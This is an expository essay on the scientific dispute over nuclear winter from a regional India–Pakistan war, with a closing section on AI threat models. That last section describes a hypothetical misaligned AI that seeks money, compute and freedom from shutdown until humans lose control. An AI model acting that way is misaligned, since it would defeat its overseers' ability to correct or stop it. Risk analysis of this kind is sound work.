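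The Kuwait fires were too small to test the whole theory of nuclear winter, so it is harder to say what they showed about it. Even if they had given off 3,400 tonnes of soot every day for ten months, they would have produced only about a million tonnes. The war in SCOPE's scenario produced about 30 million tonnes of black carbon within days.

The measurements did test some of the numbers modellers had assumed. The 1990 TTAPS reappraisal estimated that burning petroleum would turn 3 to 10% of its mass into soot and supply about a third of the soot in a nuclear war. In the combined Kuwaiti plumes, the figure was only 0.3 to 0.6% of the fuel's mass. Hobbs and Radke thought two fires in pools of spilled oil were a fairer comparison with burning storage tanks, and these gave 1.6 and 2.8%. They concluded that the assumed emissions might be too high. If the true average for oil were 2% instead of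 6%, total soot would fall by about a fifth, not enough to remove the danger in a large war.

Hobbs and Radke wrote, however, that the Kuwait smoke, though less black than expected, absorbed a slightly larger share of the light it intercepted than the smoke in recent nuclear winter calculations. Those calculations were for a mixture of smoke from burning cities, which is less black than pure oil smoke.

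The Kuwait fires are a poor guide to how high smoke from a burning city would rise. The burning wells were spread over several oil fields, and each sent up its own plume. In a firestorm, a whole district burns together and the heat drives one huge column of air upwards. The column over Hamburg in 1943 reached an estimated 13 km. But Levi and Rothman note that only about 5% of the fire-bombing raids of the Second World War started firestorms, so not every burning city would send its smoke that high.

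Critics could still fairly cite Kuwait against the idea that sunlight will lift any thick smoke into the stratosphere. In the Los Alamos simulation, sunlight lifted smoke into the stratosphere from starting heights of no more than 5 km, but the Kuwaiti smoke started at similar heights and did not reach it. Defenders could reply that the simulated clouds covered whole continents and contained far more smoke, so they would have mixed with clean air more slowly and suppressed rain more effectively. The Kuwaiti measurements could not settle this disagreement. Research then mostly stopped as the Cold War ended, until scientists returned to the question in 2007 for a much smaller war.

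## The dispute over soot from a regional nuclear war

In 2007 Brian Toon and Richard Turco, two of the five TTAPS authors, published research on a much smaller nuclear war. In their scenario, India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs over cities. Each bomb yields 15 kilotons, about as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The total is 1.5 megatons, compared with 5,000 in the main case of the 1983 TTAPS study. Toon, Turco and their colleagues concluded that the smoke could still cool the whole world for years. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the same war and found no nuclear winter.

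### From 100 fires to 5 million tonnes of soot

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, estimated the soot from each fire with much the same multiplication that the TTAPS group had used:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × share of the burned fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot left after rain

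They set the burned area at 13 square kilometres, the same as at Hiroshima. They assumed that all the fuel in that area would burn, about 2% of it would become soot (counting only black carbon), and rain would immediately remove a fifth of the soot.

If a city centre contains 20 grams of fuel per square centimetre, a fire there burns 2.6 million tonnes of fuel and makes 52,000 tonnes of soot. A hundred such fires make 5.2 million tonnes of soot, of which about 4.2 million remain after the rain. With only 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the same 100 fires make 260,000 tonnes, of which about 210,000 remain.

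Toon and colleagues found no surveys of the fuel in Indian or Pakistani cities, so they estimated it from population. They assumed 11 tonnes per resident, the average for developed countries around 1980, counting buildings, their contents and stored oil. This gave average fuel loads of 35 grams per square centimetre for the Indian targets and 28 for the Pakistani ones, and a total of 6.6 million tonnes of soot. Car ownership, household waste and other indirect measures suggested that people in poorer countries have perhaps half as much fuel each. Halving the fuel would have lowered the total to 3.3 million tonnes of soot, but Toon and colleagues did not make this correction. Climate modellers usually use a figure of 5 million tonnes, which is between the two totals.

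Estimates of the fuel load in the parts of Hamburg that burned in 1943 range from 12 to 47 grams per square centimetre, while a survey of San Jose, California, found an average of about 1. These figures are compatible because a citywide average includes the suburbs, and a small bomb aimed at the centre would miss most of them. This is also why Toon and colleagues calculated that small bombs could make about 100 times as much smoke per kiloton as the large ones in earlier studies of full-scale war.

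Five million tonnes is far below the 40 to 50 million at which the National Research Council had in 1985 expected the cooling to drop off. But the simulations of the 1980s covered only 20 to 40 days, and their model atmospheres ended at 20 to 32 km. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) used a newer climate model that could follow the soot for years. In its simulation, sunlight lifted the soot deep into the stratosphere, where even a small amount can do more harm than its weight suggests because it stays up for years.

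The journal printed the reviewers' comments on this work, and Robock, Oman and colleagues answered them in *Interactive comment on “Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts”* (2007). Michael MacCracken, who had helped write the SCOPE volume, called the scenario far-fetched and listed what he saw as worst-case assumptions. He thought the study assumed too much fuel, since most buildings in the most likely war zones are not made of wood. He also thought it assumed that too much of the fuel became soot, that rain removed too little of the soot, and that all the smoke started too high. Robock and colleagues answered that their fuel and soot figures matched those of 1980s researchers, including some with Pentagon funding. They admitted that the smoke's starting height was an assumption and said new work on it would be valuable. They also agreed that someone should survey the fuel in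 cities in developing countries.

Toon and colleagues had written that fuel and smoke were probably smaller uncertainties than the number and size of the bombs. But in the next decade of argument, both sides assumed the same bombs and disagreed about the fires.

### The same climate model with different soot

Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, repeated the calculation with a model that also included ocean currents, sea ice and atmospheric chemistry. They started with 5 million tonnes of soot at altitudes of about 9 to 13.5 km. In the model, the soot produced the lowest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years and destroyed 20 to 50% of the ozone over populated areas. Ozone in the stratosphere protects people and crops from ultraviolet light.

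The Los Alamos study, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018), used the same climate model but calculated the soot's height instead of assuming it. The researchers first simulated the explosion and fire in detail with a program called HIGRAD-FIRETEC. They got about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, most of it low enough for weather to remove.

They then reran the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at the height their rivals had chosen. G. D. Hess, a retired meteorologist who belonged to neither group, compares the results in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020).

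| | Mills and colleagues | Los Alamos, using its rivals' soot | Los Alamos, using its own soot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soot (million tonnes) | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Starting height | 9–13.5 km | About 9–13 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Time for soot to fall to 37% | 8.7 years | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Clear effect on global temperature | More than a decade | A decade or longer | At most 5 years, and much smaller |

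Swapping the inputs shows which step of the causal chain the two groups disagree about. When the Los Alamos team ran its climate simulation with the other group's assumption of soot at 9 to 13 km, it also got severe and lasting cooling. The groups therefore agree about how the climate would respond to soot at that height, and the dispute is mainly about whether the soot gets that high.

The 1.3-million-tonne difference in soot matters less. Hess points out that the soot in the Los Alamos simulation disappeared about as fast as in earlier studies of only 1 million tonnes. Rain in the Los Alamos simulation removed 78% of the soot below 9 km within two months, while in the simulation by Mills and colleagues, 60 to 70% of the soot had reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

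The swap cannot test the climate model itself, because both groups used the same one.

The two soot totals are also more alike than the fires that produced them. The Los Alamos team simulated fires that burned much less fuel but assumed that all the carbon in it turned into soot, which the team later estimated had exaggerated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Dividing 3.7 million tonnes by those factors gives 37,000 to 370,000 tonnes, a range that includes the 210,000 tonnes in the worked example with 1 gram of fuel. If cities have so little fuel to burn, the fires would produce too little soot for its height to matter much.

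### The comment and reply of 2019

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos study in 2019, and the team answered in its *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner and colleagues, 2019).

The comment's main objection was to the target, an Atlanta suburb. The Los Alamos team chose it because they had good data on Atlanta's buildings and vegetation and were reluctant to simulate an attack on a foreign city. Robock and his co-authors calculated that the suburb had only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre in the 13 square kilometres around the explosion, and 0.91 across the whole simulated area. Firestorms in the Second World War needed at least about 4 grams per square centimetre. All 100 Indian and Pakistani targets had more than ten times as much fuel as the suburb, at least by Toon's population method.

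Reisner and colleagues replied with two new simulations, one with 4 grams of fuel and one with 72, near the top of Toon's range. Soot roughly doubled with four times the original fuel and rose only about sixfold with 72 times. They explained that an intense fire uses up oxygen faster than the wind can replace it, so extra fuel adds less and less soot. By their figures, the share of soot that reached the stratosphere stayed at about 6%.

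These simulations are a serious response to the criticism that more fuel would have changed the results. But a shortage of oxygen slows a fire without removing the fuel, and the original simulation covered only 40 minutes, so the remaining fuel could have burned later. Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, looked for an oxygen shortage in their simulated fires and found that air rushing in at up to 15 metres per second would prevent one. Their fires had only 1.3 grams of fuel per square centimetre, though, so this result does not establish what would happen with 72 grams.

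Robock and his co-authors also objected that the simulation was too short, since the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg lasted for hours. The Los Alamos team answered that paper and other fine fuels burn first and produce most of the soot that can reach high altitudes, while furniture and timber smoulder later and contribute little. The timing of the Hiroshima fire is evidence against this. According to Toon and colleagues, the bomb exploded at about 8:15 in the morning, the fires took half an hour to become widespread, and the most violent burning lasted from 11 until 3 in the afternoon. A simulation of the first 40 minutes would have ended two hours before the firestorm began.

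The two sides disagreed about the wind speed in Reisner and colleagues' simulation. Strong wind spreads a fire sideways and tilts its smoke, and firestorms in the Second World War formed only in winds below about 3.6 metres per second. The critics objected that the simulation's surface winds were high. Reisner and colleagues replied that they were 2.4 metres per second, but a year later Redfern's team, which included Toon and Bardeen, gave the figure as 6. The difference could greatly affect how much smoke rises to high altitude. In Redfern's simulations of a fire 2 km in radius, 9% of the smoke rose above 9 km with a background wind of 2.5 metres per second, but less than 2% with a wind of 5. The wind made much less difference for a fire of twice that radius.

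Another objection was that the simulated air was completely dry. When moist air rises and cools, its water vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat, which pushes the air higher. Intense wildfires can create thunderstorms this way. Reisner and colleagues agreed that the effect needs more research, but pointed out that the same clouds would produce rain, which might remove more soot than the 20% Mills and colleagues had assumed.

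The 2018 paper had called the simulated fire a firestorm. In the reply, the Los Alamos team accepted that it was not one. The team's best argument was that a firestorm is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities anyway, because most of their buildings are concrete. These would not burn readily, and the blast would knock many of them down, burying the fuel in rubble and cutting off its air. That would leave a smouldering centre inside a ring of fire. The wartime firestorms are a weaker guide than they look, because Hiroshima was largely wooden and Hamburg was not hit by a nuclear blast. Reisner said in a lecture that November that his newer simulations had not produced a firestorm in Los Angeles or Chicago either, even with a 100-kiloton bomb.

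Concrete buildings have flammable contents. One survey of Indian offices found 1.9 grams of fuel per square centimetre on each floor, about the same as in Britain. A ten-storey building with that much on every floor would hold 19 grams per square centimetre of ground it covers, although streets and gaps between buildings lower the average for a district. Toon's estimates of the amount of fuel could therefore be roughly right, even if the Los Alamos team is right that much of it would not burn. Neither group has measured how well office furniture burns under a collapsed concrete building.

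### Moist air and hotter fires

Wagman and colleagues at Livermore ran their own simulations with different fire and climate models. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) reports that with 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, rain and other processes quickly removed the soot, and the average global climate did not change. With 16 grams per square centimetre and 100 simultaneous fires like past urban firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the ground.

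This result supports the Los Alamos team's conclusion for a place with as little fuel as an Atlanta suburb, but it supports Toon's group if Indian and Pakistani cities have as much fuel as Toon estimated and that fuel burns. Livermore's scientists described all 100 bombs starting such fires as a worst case. Nagasaki, for example, burned in 1945 without a firestorm, probably because of its hills.

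In 2022, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley, examined the missing moisture. Dry air expands as it rises and cools by about 10°C per kilometre, while the air around it gets only about 6°C colder. A dry plume of smoke therefore loses about 4°C of its temperature advantage with each kilometre. To reach the tropical stratosphere, about 15 km up, it would have to be roughly 60°C hotter than its surroundings at a height of 1 km. Because plumes also mix with cooler air, one from a fire 1 km in radius might need to be 300°C hotter.

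In their simulations, large urban fires produced plumes only 20 to 30°C hotter than the surrounding air at that height. Even the most favourable fire they considered, with a radius of 10 km and extreme heat, reached only about half of what it needed. They concluded that dry plumes cannot lift soot into the stratosphere in the tropics and middle latitudes.

Tarshish and Romps then recreated the atmosphere from the Los Alamos study. In dry air, the soot settled at about 5 km. When they raised the relative humidity to 70%, it rose to 12 km, where the stratosphere began in this simulation. Any humidity above 50% lifted it that high, and air with 20% or less behaved much like dry air.

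This is the strongest evidence against the Los Alamos team's conclusion. The team's fire model seems correct for dry air, but dry-air results are a poor guide to a fire in a humid city. Tarshish and Romps based the strength of their fire on the modest amount of fuel in the Atlanta suburb, so they did not need Toon's high estimates to lift the soot. But they did not model the removal of soot by rain, which the Los Alamos team had raised as the other half of the problem. The stratosphere over India and Pakistan also begins at 16 to 19 km, so soot at 12 km would still have to rise further to reach it.

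Redfern and colleagues found that moisture can either increase or reduce the share of smoke that rises high into the atmosphere. In their simulations of the smaller fire, 9% of the smoke rose above 9 km in dry air, compared with 31% at a humidity of 75%. At a humidity of 25%, only 7% rose that high, because falling rain and ice dragged some of the smoke down.

It may seem odd that Tarshish and Romps lifted soot to 12 km with about as much fuel as Livermore's scientists had used in the case where it did no harm. The explanation may be how fast the fuel burns:

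heat output = fuel per square metre × energy per kilogram ÷ burning time

Burning wood releases about 15 million joules per kilogram. If 1 gram per square centimetre (10 kg per square metre) burns in an hour, the heat output is about 40 kilowatts per square metre, close to the figure Tarshish and Romps used. If the same amount of wood burns over four hours, the output is about 10 kilowatts per square metre, the same as in the weakest fire Livermore simulated. With 20 grams per square centimetre, the output is over 200 kilowatts per square metre even if the fire lasts four hours.

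In *How Sensible Heat Release and Water Vapor Emissions from Fires* (2026), Müller, Senf and Tegen simulated extreme wildfires and found that deep storm clouds formed abruptly once the heat passed 50 kilowatts per square metre. Below this threshold, the smoke stayed low. The threshold probably depends on the weather and the shape of the fire, since a fire that Tarshish and Romps simulated at 40 kilowatts per square metre also produced a tall plume. But if city fires have a similar threshold, a moderate error in estimating the fuel or the burning time could determine whether a model puts almost no soot or a lot of it in the upper atmosphere.

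Tarshish and Romps could not reproduce the Los Alamos fire exactly because the Los Alamos team had neither published nor archived the fire's heat output, so they estimated its size from a picture in the team's paper and its heat from the amount of fuel. Critics have complained that data and code from Los Alamos are hard to obtain, but Redfern's team used an open-source weather model that anyone can run. The Los Alamos team showed how useful it is to put a rival's numbers into one's own model, and its critics should be able to do the same with the Los Alamos fire.

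### Wildfire smoke that lifted itself

One of the 2007 reviewers objected that they knew of no evidence that sunlight lifts particles by heating them. In 2017, wildfires in British Columbia sent smoke into the lower stratosphere. Pengfei Yu and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, reported in Science in 2019 that this smoke rose from about 12 to 23 km within two months because sunlight heated the black carbon in it.

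Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 behaved similarly, reaching 16 km during an outbreak around New Year. *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, from the atmospheric research institute IMKTRO in Karlsruhe, describes simulations of this outbreak from 2025 and 2026. In these simulations, the heat of the fires contributed most to the smoke's height. Moisture from the burning vegetation strengthened the clouds, and sunlight then lifted the smoke further as it drifted away. Models with a coarse grid underestimated the height because they spread the heat of the most intense fires over too large an area.

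Both sides of the soot dispute cite wildfires. Toon's group uses them as evidence that smoke lifts itself, while Reisner and colleagues cite large forest fires and volcanic eruptions to support their finding that significant cooling is very unlikely. The first argument is better, because wildfire smoke rises through the stratosphere much as smoke from a war would, but wildfires are a poor guide to how much soot a war would produce. The Australian fires put about 900,000 tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, but only 2.5% of it, about 22,500 tonnes, was black carbon. That is less than 0.5% of the 5 million tonnes in the war scenario, so it is not surprising that no noticeable winter followed.

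The wildfires resolve the reviewer's objection and are strong evidence that soot can keep rising once it is high enough. They cannot show that smoke from a city would get that high, and the smoke from Kuwait's oil fires did not. Researchers have no good measurement of the closest analogue, a burning city. Estimates of the height of the smoke over Hamburg range from 9 to 13 km.

### How long the soot stays up

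Newer simulations have cast some doubt on the climate model that Mills and Reisner shared. Wagman and colleagues found that soot affected sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. In December 2025, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues published *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, which added results from a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. They simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot over the United States and Russia, at about the height Toon's group had chosen. More than two-thirds of the soot never rose above about 15 km and left the simulated atmosphere within the first year. The amount above that height fell to 37% of its peak in roughly three and a half years.

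In simulations by Cheung and colleagues, no more than 2 million of 12 million tonnes of soot were ever above 15 km. Doubling the soot to 24 million tonnes raised this maximum to 5.2 million, because a thicker cloud absorbs more sunlight, which lifts it more. If the pattern continues below 12 million tonnes, an even smaller share of 5 million would get that high. But they did not simulate 5 million tonnes, and they released the soot in January over countries with weak winter sunlight. The stronger sunlight over India and Pakistan would probably lift it faster.

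The Canadian model also produced a brief warming before lasting cooling. In the first northern summer after the release of 12 million tonnes of soot, the average surface temperature was about 0.4°C above normal, because the hot soot radiated heat down towards the ground. Other groups should check whether this happens in their models, since the Canadian one represents the stratosphere only coarsely.

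These results suggest that Mills and colleagues may have overestimated how long the soot would last, perhaps by a factor of two. They are not enough to support the Los Alamos conclusion, because a few years of cooling could still ruin several harvests. Redfern and colleagues cite an expected cooling of about 1.25°C for several years after the 1.5-megaton war. A war may also be larger now than it would have been in 2007. In 2019 Toon and colleagues considered a war in which India and Pakistan use 250 weapons of more modern design, and estimated that it would send 16 to 36 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere.

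The most useful missing measurement is still a survey of how much flammable material the cities of India and Pakistan contain, which Robock and MacCracken discussed in 2007. In 2020, Hess again called for surveys of actual buildings, and Robock has said that his group is compiling building inventories. Reisner's team at Los Alamos has begun adding cloud formation and soot chemistry to its fire model and testing whether modern building materials will burn.

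## Official reviews of nuclear winter research

When researchers publish opposite answers about the same war, a government can ask a committee to resolve the disagreement, as the US Congress did in its defence act for the 2021 fiscal year. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published the resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. Their National Research Council had already reviewed nuclear winter in 1985. The 1985 committee estimated how much smoke a large war would produce, but the 2025 committee, with 40 more years of research to draw on, gave no estimate of the smoke or the cooling.

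### How the committee worked

Congress told the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs Los Alamos and Livermore, to commission the National Academies' study, and the agency paid for it. The Academies state that the study's conclusions do not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

Some of the 15 committee members had worked on the question. Katherine Lundquist of Livermore co-wrote the laboratory's 2020 study of a regional war. Nicole Lovenduski of the University of Colorado had published with Toon and Robock on how nuclear war would damage the ozone layer. The committee also invited the main opponents to speak. According to the National Academies, those invited included Toon and Robock as well as Jon Reisner and two other Los Alamos scientists.

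In the first of the study's two phases, members with security clearances used classified information to evaluate the models that estimate how much soot and other material the explosions and fires would release. The public summary of this phase was to leave out specific war scenarios, so outsiders cannot check how the classified models treat a particular war. In the second phase, the whole committee reviewed the open scientific literature.

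The committee ran no climate or fire models and did not estimate how any particular war would affect the climate. Its instructions also excluded radioactive fallout. This matters little to the dispute over soot, but it means the study omits one of the main environmental effects of a nuclear war.

### Six stages and four wars

The committee divided the causal chain into six stages: how countries use their weapons, what burns and what the fires emit, how high the smoke rises and how long it lasts, how the climate and oceans respond, what happens to ecosystems, and what happens to people. For each stage, it listed what researchers do not know.

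It also described four wars for future studies to model: an exchange of 2,000 warheads between major powers, one of 400 warheads, one of 150 warheads between regional powers, and a single explosion. The committee thought it more plausible that a country would use about half its weapons, whereas some earlier studies had assumed it would use all of them. It also expected military planners to mostly choose targets outside cities, while in the India–Pakistan scenario of 2007 all 100 bombs exploded over cities. The choice of targets matters a great deal because most of the fuel is in cities, but atmospheric research cannot settle which targets a government would choose.

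The committee considered the climate's response relatively well understood. It found the largest uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, and in the effects on ecosystems and society.

Estimates of famine, the last stage, depend heavily on assumptions about how people would behave. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, cite simulations in which 5 million tonnes of black smoke cut the world's production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year. For a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes into the stratosphere, they put deaths from hunger at about 6 billion. This figure pessimistically assumes that international trade stops, but optimistically assumes that nobody wastes food and that people eat much of what they now feed to livestock. It leaves out shortages of fertilizer, seeds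 and transport, which would make the famine worse.

Some steps in the chain can shrink the total uncertainty, so the committee goes too far in saying that it always grows. If smoke blocked nearly all the sunlight, for example, crops would fail, and doubling the smoke would not change that. At the other extreme, the committee accepts that a small enough amount of smoke would cool the world by less than a tenth of a degree. Uncertainty about the amount of smoke therefore matters most for wars between these extremes, including the regional war that the two sides have argued about since 2018.

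### What the committee said about the rival studies

Ross observes that the committee largely avoided saying which studies deserved more trust. In the introduction to its report, the committee describes the 2007 and 2018 results one after the other without judging between them. But it criticizes both sides in the chapter on fire.

Toon's group assumed that 2% of the burned fuel becomes black carbon. The National Academies committee notes that this is more than 2.6 times the average for burning buildings, which is about 0.8%. Oil burned on the sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill produced 4 to 5%, so a district with large oil tanks could be well above the average for buildings. The Los Alamos team assumed that all the carbon became soot, which is an upper bound, and the committee thought that a measured value would have reduced the study's climate effect to almost nothing. If both sides used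 0.8%, the 5 million tonnes that climate modellers usually assume would drop to about 2 million, and the Los Alamos total of 3.7 million would drop to about 30,000. More realistic emissions would therefore move the totals much further apart.

The committee also doubted that every bomb would start a mass fire, as many climate studies assume. It cited old criteria for a firestorm, which include enough fuel, light winds and at least half the buildings in the area burning at once. It knew of no climate study that had applied them. A study of Washington, DC, found between 3 and 38 tonnes of fuel per person, depending on land use, whereas Toon's group had assumed 11 tonnes everywhere.

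The committee's recommendations also addressed weaknesses in both sides' work. It wanted researchers to stop assuming how high the smoke starts, which the Los Alamos team had criticized its rivals for doing. It also wanted models of rising smoke to include moisture, which the Los Alamos fire simulation had left out.

The National Academies committee made one rough calculation, using the Australian wildfires of 2019–20. It estimated that the fires produced 7.5 million tonnes of smoke particles, of which 1.1 million, or 15%, reached the stratosphere. Both tonnages are very uncertain, and when the committee simulated the errors, the average share was 28%, plus or minus 27 percentage points. That range includes both the Los Alamos figure of about 6% and a share of 50%, so data from these fires, the best-observed natural analogue, cannot yet show which side is right.

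### Linking the models

The committee's main proposal is a series of model intercomparisons, one for each part of the causal chain from fires to climate to crops and food. The lower and upper bounds of the results from each comparison would be used as fixed inputs to the next.

Suppose two groups simulate the same war. Group A predicts 1.1°C of cooling and Group B predicts 0.1°C, but each has used its own fire model and its own climate model, so nobody can tell which of these caused the difference. In a linked comparison, both groups would first simulate fires in the same city. Say that their estimates of the soot reaching the stratosphere are 4 million and 0.5 million tonnes. Each group then runs its climate model with both amounts:

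| Soot in the stratosphere | Cooling in Group A's climate model | Cooling in Group B's climate model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million tonnes | 0.15°C | 0.1°C |
| 4 million tonnes | 1.1°C | 0.9°C |

Given the same soot, the climate models differ by at most 0.2°C, but changing the soot makes a difference of at least 0.8°C in either model. The groups' disagreement is therefore mostly about the fires, and another year spent improving the climate models would do little to resolve it. Crop modellers could test their own models with both 0.1°C and 1.1°C of cooling, without waiting for the fire modellers to agree.

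The Los Alamos team did something similar in 2018 when it ran its own climate simulation with its rivals' soot assumptions, but both sides used the same climate model. The committee's scheme would involve more models and more stages.

Combining the bounds from each stage would produce a range, not a probability. If the bounds at each of three stages differ by a factor of four, the combined low and high results differ by a factor of 64, although all three stages are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. The true value could also fall outside the range if, for example, all the fire models left out moisture.

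Measurements would help with this, and the committee recommended collecting better data on what cities contain. Its literature review includes a survey of offices in Islamabad, where fuel averaged 3.2 grams per square centimetre of floor, but figures from such surveys exclude the spaces between buildings and are based on the assumption that everything burns. The committee declined to rank its recommendations because they involve so many disciplines and agencies. This was overcautious, since it had already identified fires as one of the most uncertain stages, and every later stage depends on them. It could reasonably have put fuel surveys and fire experiments first.

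The proposal appears to have no federal funder. *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Daniel, 2025) quotes the committee's co-chair, Antonio Busalacchi, calling for "a whole-of-government approach". But in August 2026 Robock and colleagues wrote that key federal agencies had no money to study the effects of nuclear war. They want Congress to make the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency model these effects. The agency's current models cover blast and some fallout but not the climate.

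### Two readings of the same study

Robock and colleagues conclude from the study that the question is "no longer whether nuclear war could produce severe environmental effects". They think the remaining task is to work out how the catastrophe would unfold and how bad it would be. They quote the National Academies preface, which says that fires from a nuclear war could "alter life on Earth to a degree never seen before in human history". The original sentence continues "if a large quantity of smoke is produced". Robock and colleagues left out this condition, which is what the two sides disagree about. Elsewhere in the article they are more careful, and name the behaviour of fires in bombed cities as a key unknown.

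Others put more weight on the uncertainty about how much soot would reach high altitude. The National Academies committee wrote that reasonable assumptions about the smoke can lead to "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario". Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that committee members said at the launch that only the larger wars would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, and that the result of a smaller war would depend on the circumstances.

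Both readings are partly right. The evidence easily supports the claim that a large war could cause severe cooling, since "could" means only that it is possible. It is still unclear whether a regional war would have any global effect, and Robock and colleagues are wrong to treat the study as having settled that question.

### Does the employer explain the result?

Ross sees the same split between civilian scientists and the weapons laboratories in recent research as in the 1980s. He argues that the laboratories still have a reason to play down the damage to the climate. If a first strike would ruin the attacker's own climate, which Robock and Toon call "self-assured destruction", weapons suited to a first strike would be less useful.

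Employers do not determine findings, since weapons laboratories have published evidence that nuclear war could cool the climate. Livermore did so in 2020 for intense fires, and both Livermore and Los Alamos did so in the 1980s. Civilian scientists do not always find the most severe effects. Thompson and Schneider, who argued for a milder "nuclear autumn" in 1986, worked at a civilian research centre, and the Berkeley physicists who criticized the Los Alamos study confirmed its result for dry air. Ross's pattern fits the Los Alamos team since 2018 much better than it fits weapons laboratories in general.

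A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Employers may influence which cases scientists study and how they describe the results. For example, Livermore called its 100 simultaneous firestorms a worst case, and Los Alamos chose a suburb with little fuel. But the 2025 committee also thought it unlikely that every bomb would start a mass fire, so Livermore's description was reasonable whatever its motive. Toon's group did not reduce its fuel estimate when indirect evidence suggested that it might be too high by a factor of two. Ross accepts that neither side has been politically neutral, and Robock and colleagues openly support nuclear disarmament.

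Ross's strongest complaint is that the laboratories' scientists do not collaborate with civilian researchers, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications. Such secrecy makes bias harder to detect.

The laboratories argue on scientific grounds that they calculated how high the smoke would rise, while others assumed it. On the politics, Ross quotes Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist who spoke to the committee in September 2023. Dubey said that the subject had implications for national security, which was not his field, and that scientists needed to be "very even handed". He also suggested that fear of the consequences might restrain the United States more than its less open rivals. Ross replies that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took nuclear winter more seriously than the Reagan administration did, which is a good answer to Dubey's remark about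 rivals. But Ross also interprets the call for even-handedness as a preference for moderate estimates, and Dubey doesn't say that in the quoted passage.

The employer's interest is a reason to check a study's assumptions closely, but it can't show whether they are wrong. Any bias at Los Alamos would have to be in the fire simulation, because the two sides agree about how the climate would respond. Outsiders can check the simulation for bias if the laboratory releases the data.

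### The United Nations panel

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of the subject since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained, according to Ross. The panel has 21 members and is due to report in 2027. Its scope is wider than the American committee's because it includes radiological effects as well as climate, public health, farming and the world economy.

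One member is a Los Alamos scientist who took part in the soot dispute, which could make the report harder to dismiss as the work of one camp. A member who knows the Los Alamos simulations can also correct others' mistakes in describing them, and could press the laboratory to release the fire's heat output. The panel might also get both sides to say in advance what evidence would change their minds, such as how much fuel per square metre a survey of Lahore or Mumbai would have to find.

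Putting scientists from both sides on a panel still falls well short of an adversarial collaboration. One scientist cannot commit a laboratory to a conclusion, and a panel that needs everyone's agreement may settle on wording vague enough for both sides to accept. The American committee also included scientists who had published with each side, and it produced a long list of uncertainties. Unless somebody surveys whole districts of Indian and Pakistani cities before the panel reports, its members will have to estimate the amount of fuel there from indirect evidence, as Toon's group did in 2007.

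## AI threat models and the evidence on their steps

Los Alamos and its critics agree on the causal chain from burning cities to failed harvests and argue about a few of its steps. AI researchers have no such shared chain. They have several threat models, which are explicit accounts of how building AI systems could lead to catastrophe. These accounts start from different causes, so an experiment that matters a lot to one may be almost irrelevant to another.

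### Four accounts

The best-known threat model is takeover by a misaligned system, one whose aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. In this model, companies build systems that plan and act better than people do, and training leaves some of them with aims nobody chose. These systems try to get money, computing power and freedom from being switched off, because those are useful for almost any aim, and eventually people cannot regain control. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out this chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a far more confident version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they cannot choose a system's aims precisely, and that nobody could stop a system much cleverer than humanity.

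*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that involves no hostile system or sudden leap in ability. Governments and companies have always needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to look after people. As AI does more of this work, that reason weakens. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it, but people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of this scenario as a flowchart, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they cannot afford basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

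In the misuse account, the harmful aim belongs to a person. Someone who wants to make a pathogen or disable a power grid gets access to a capable AI system, its safeguards fail, it supplies skills the attacker lacked, and society's defences fail to stop the attack. The early steps have already happened. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fell into seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. But a list of disrupted attempts cannot show how many others went unnoticed or how close any came to mass harm.

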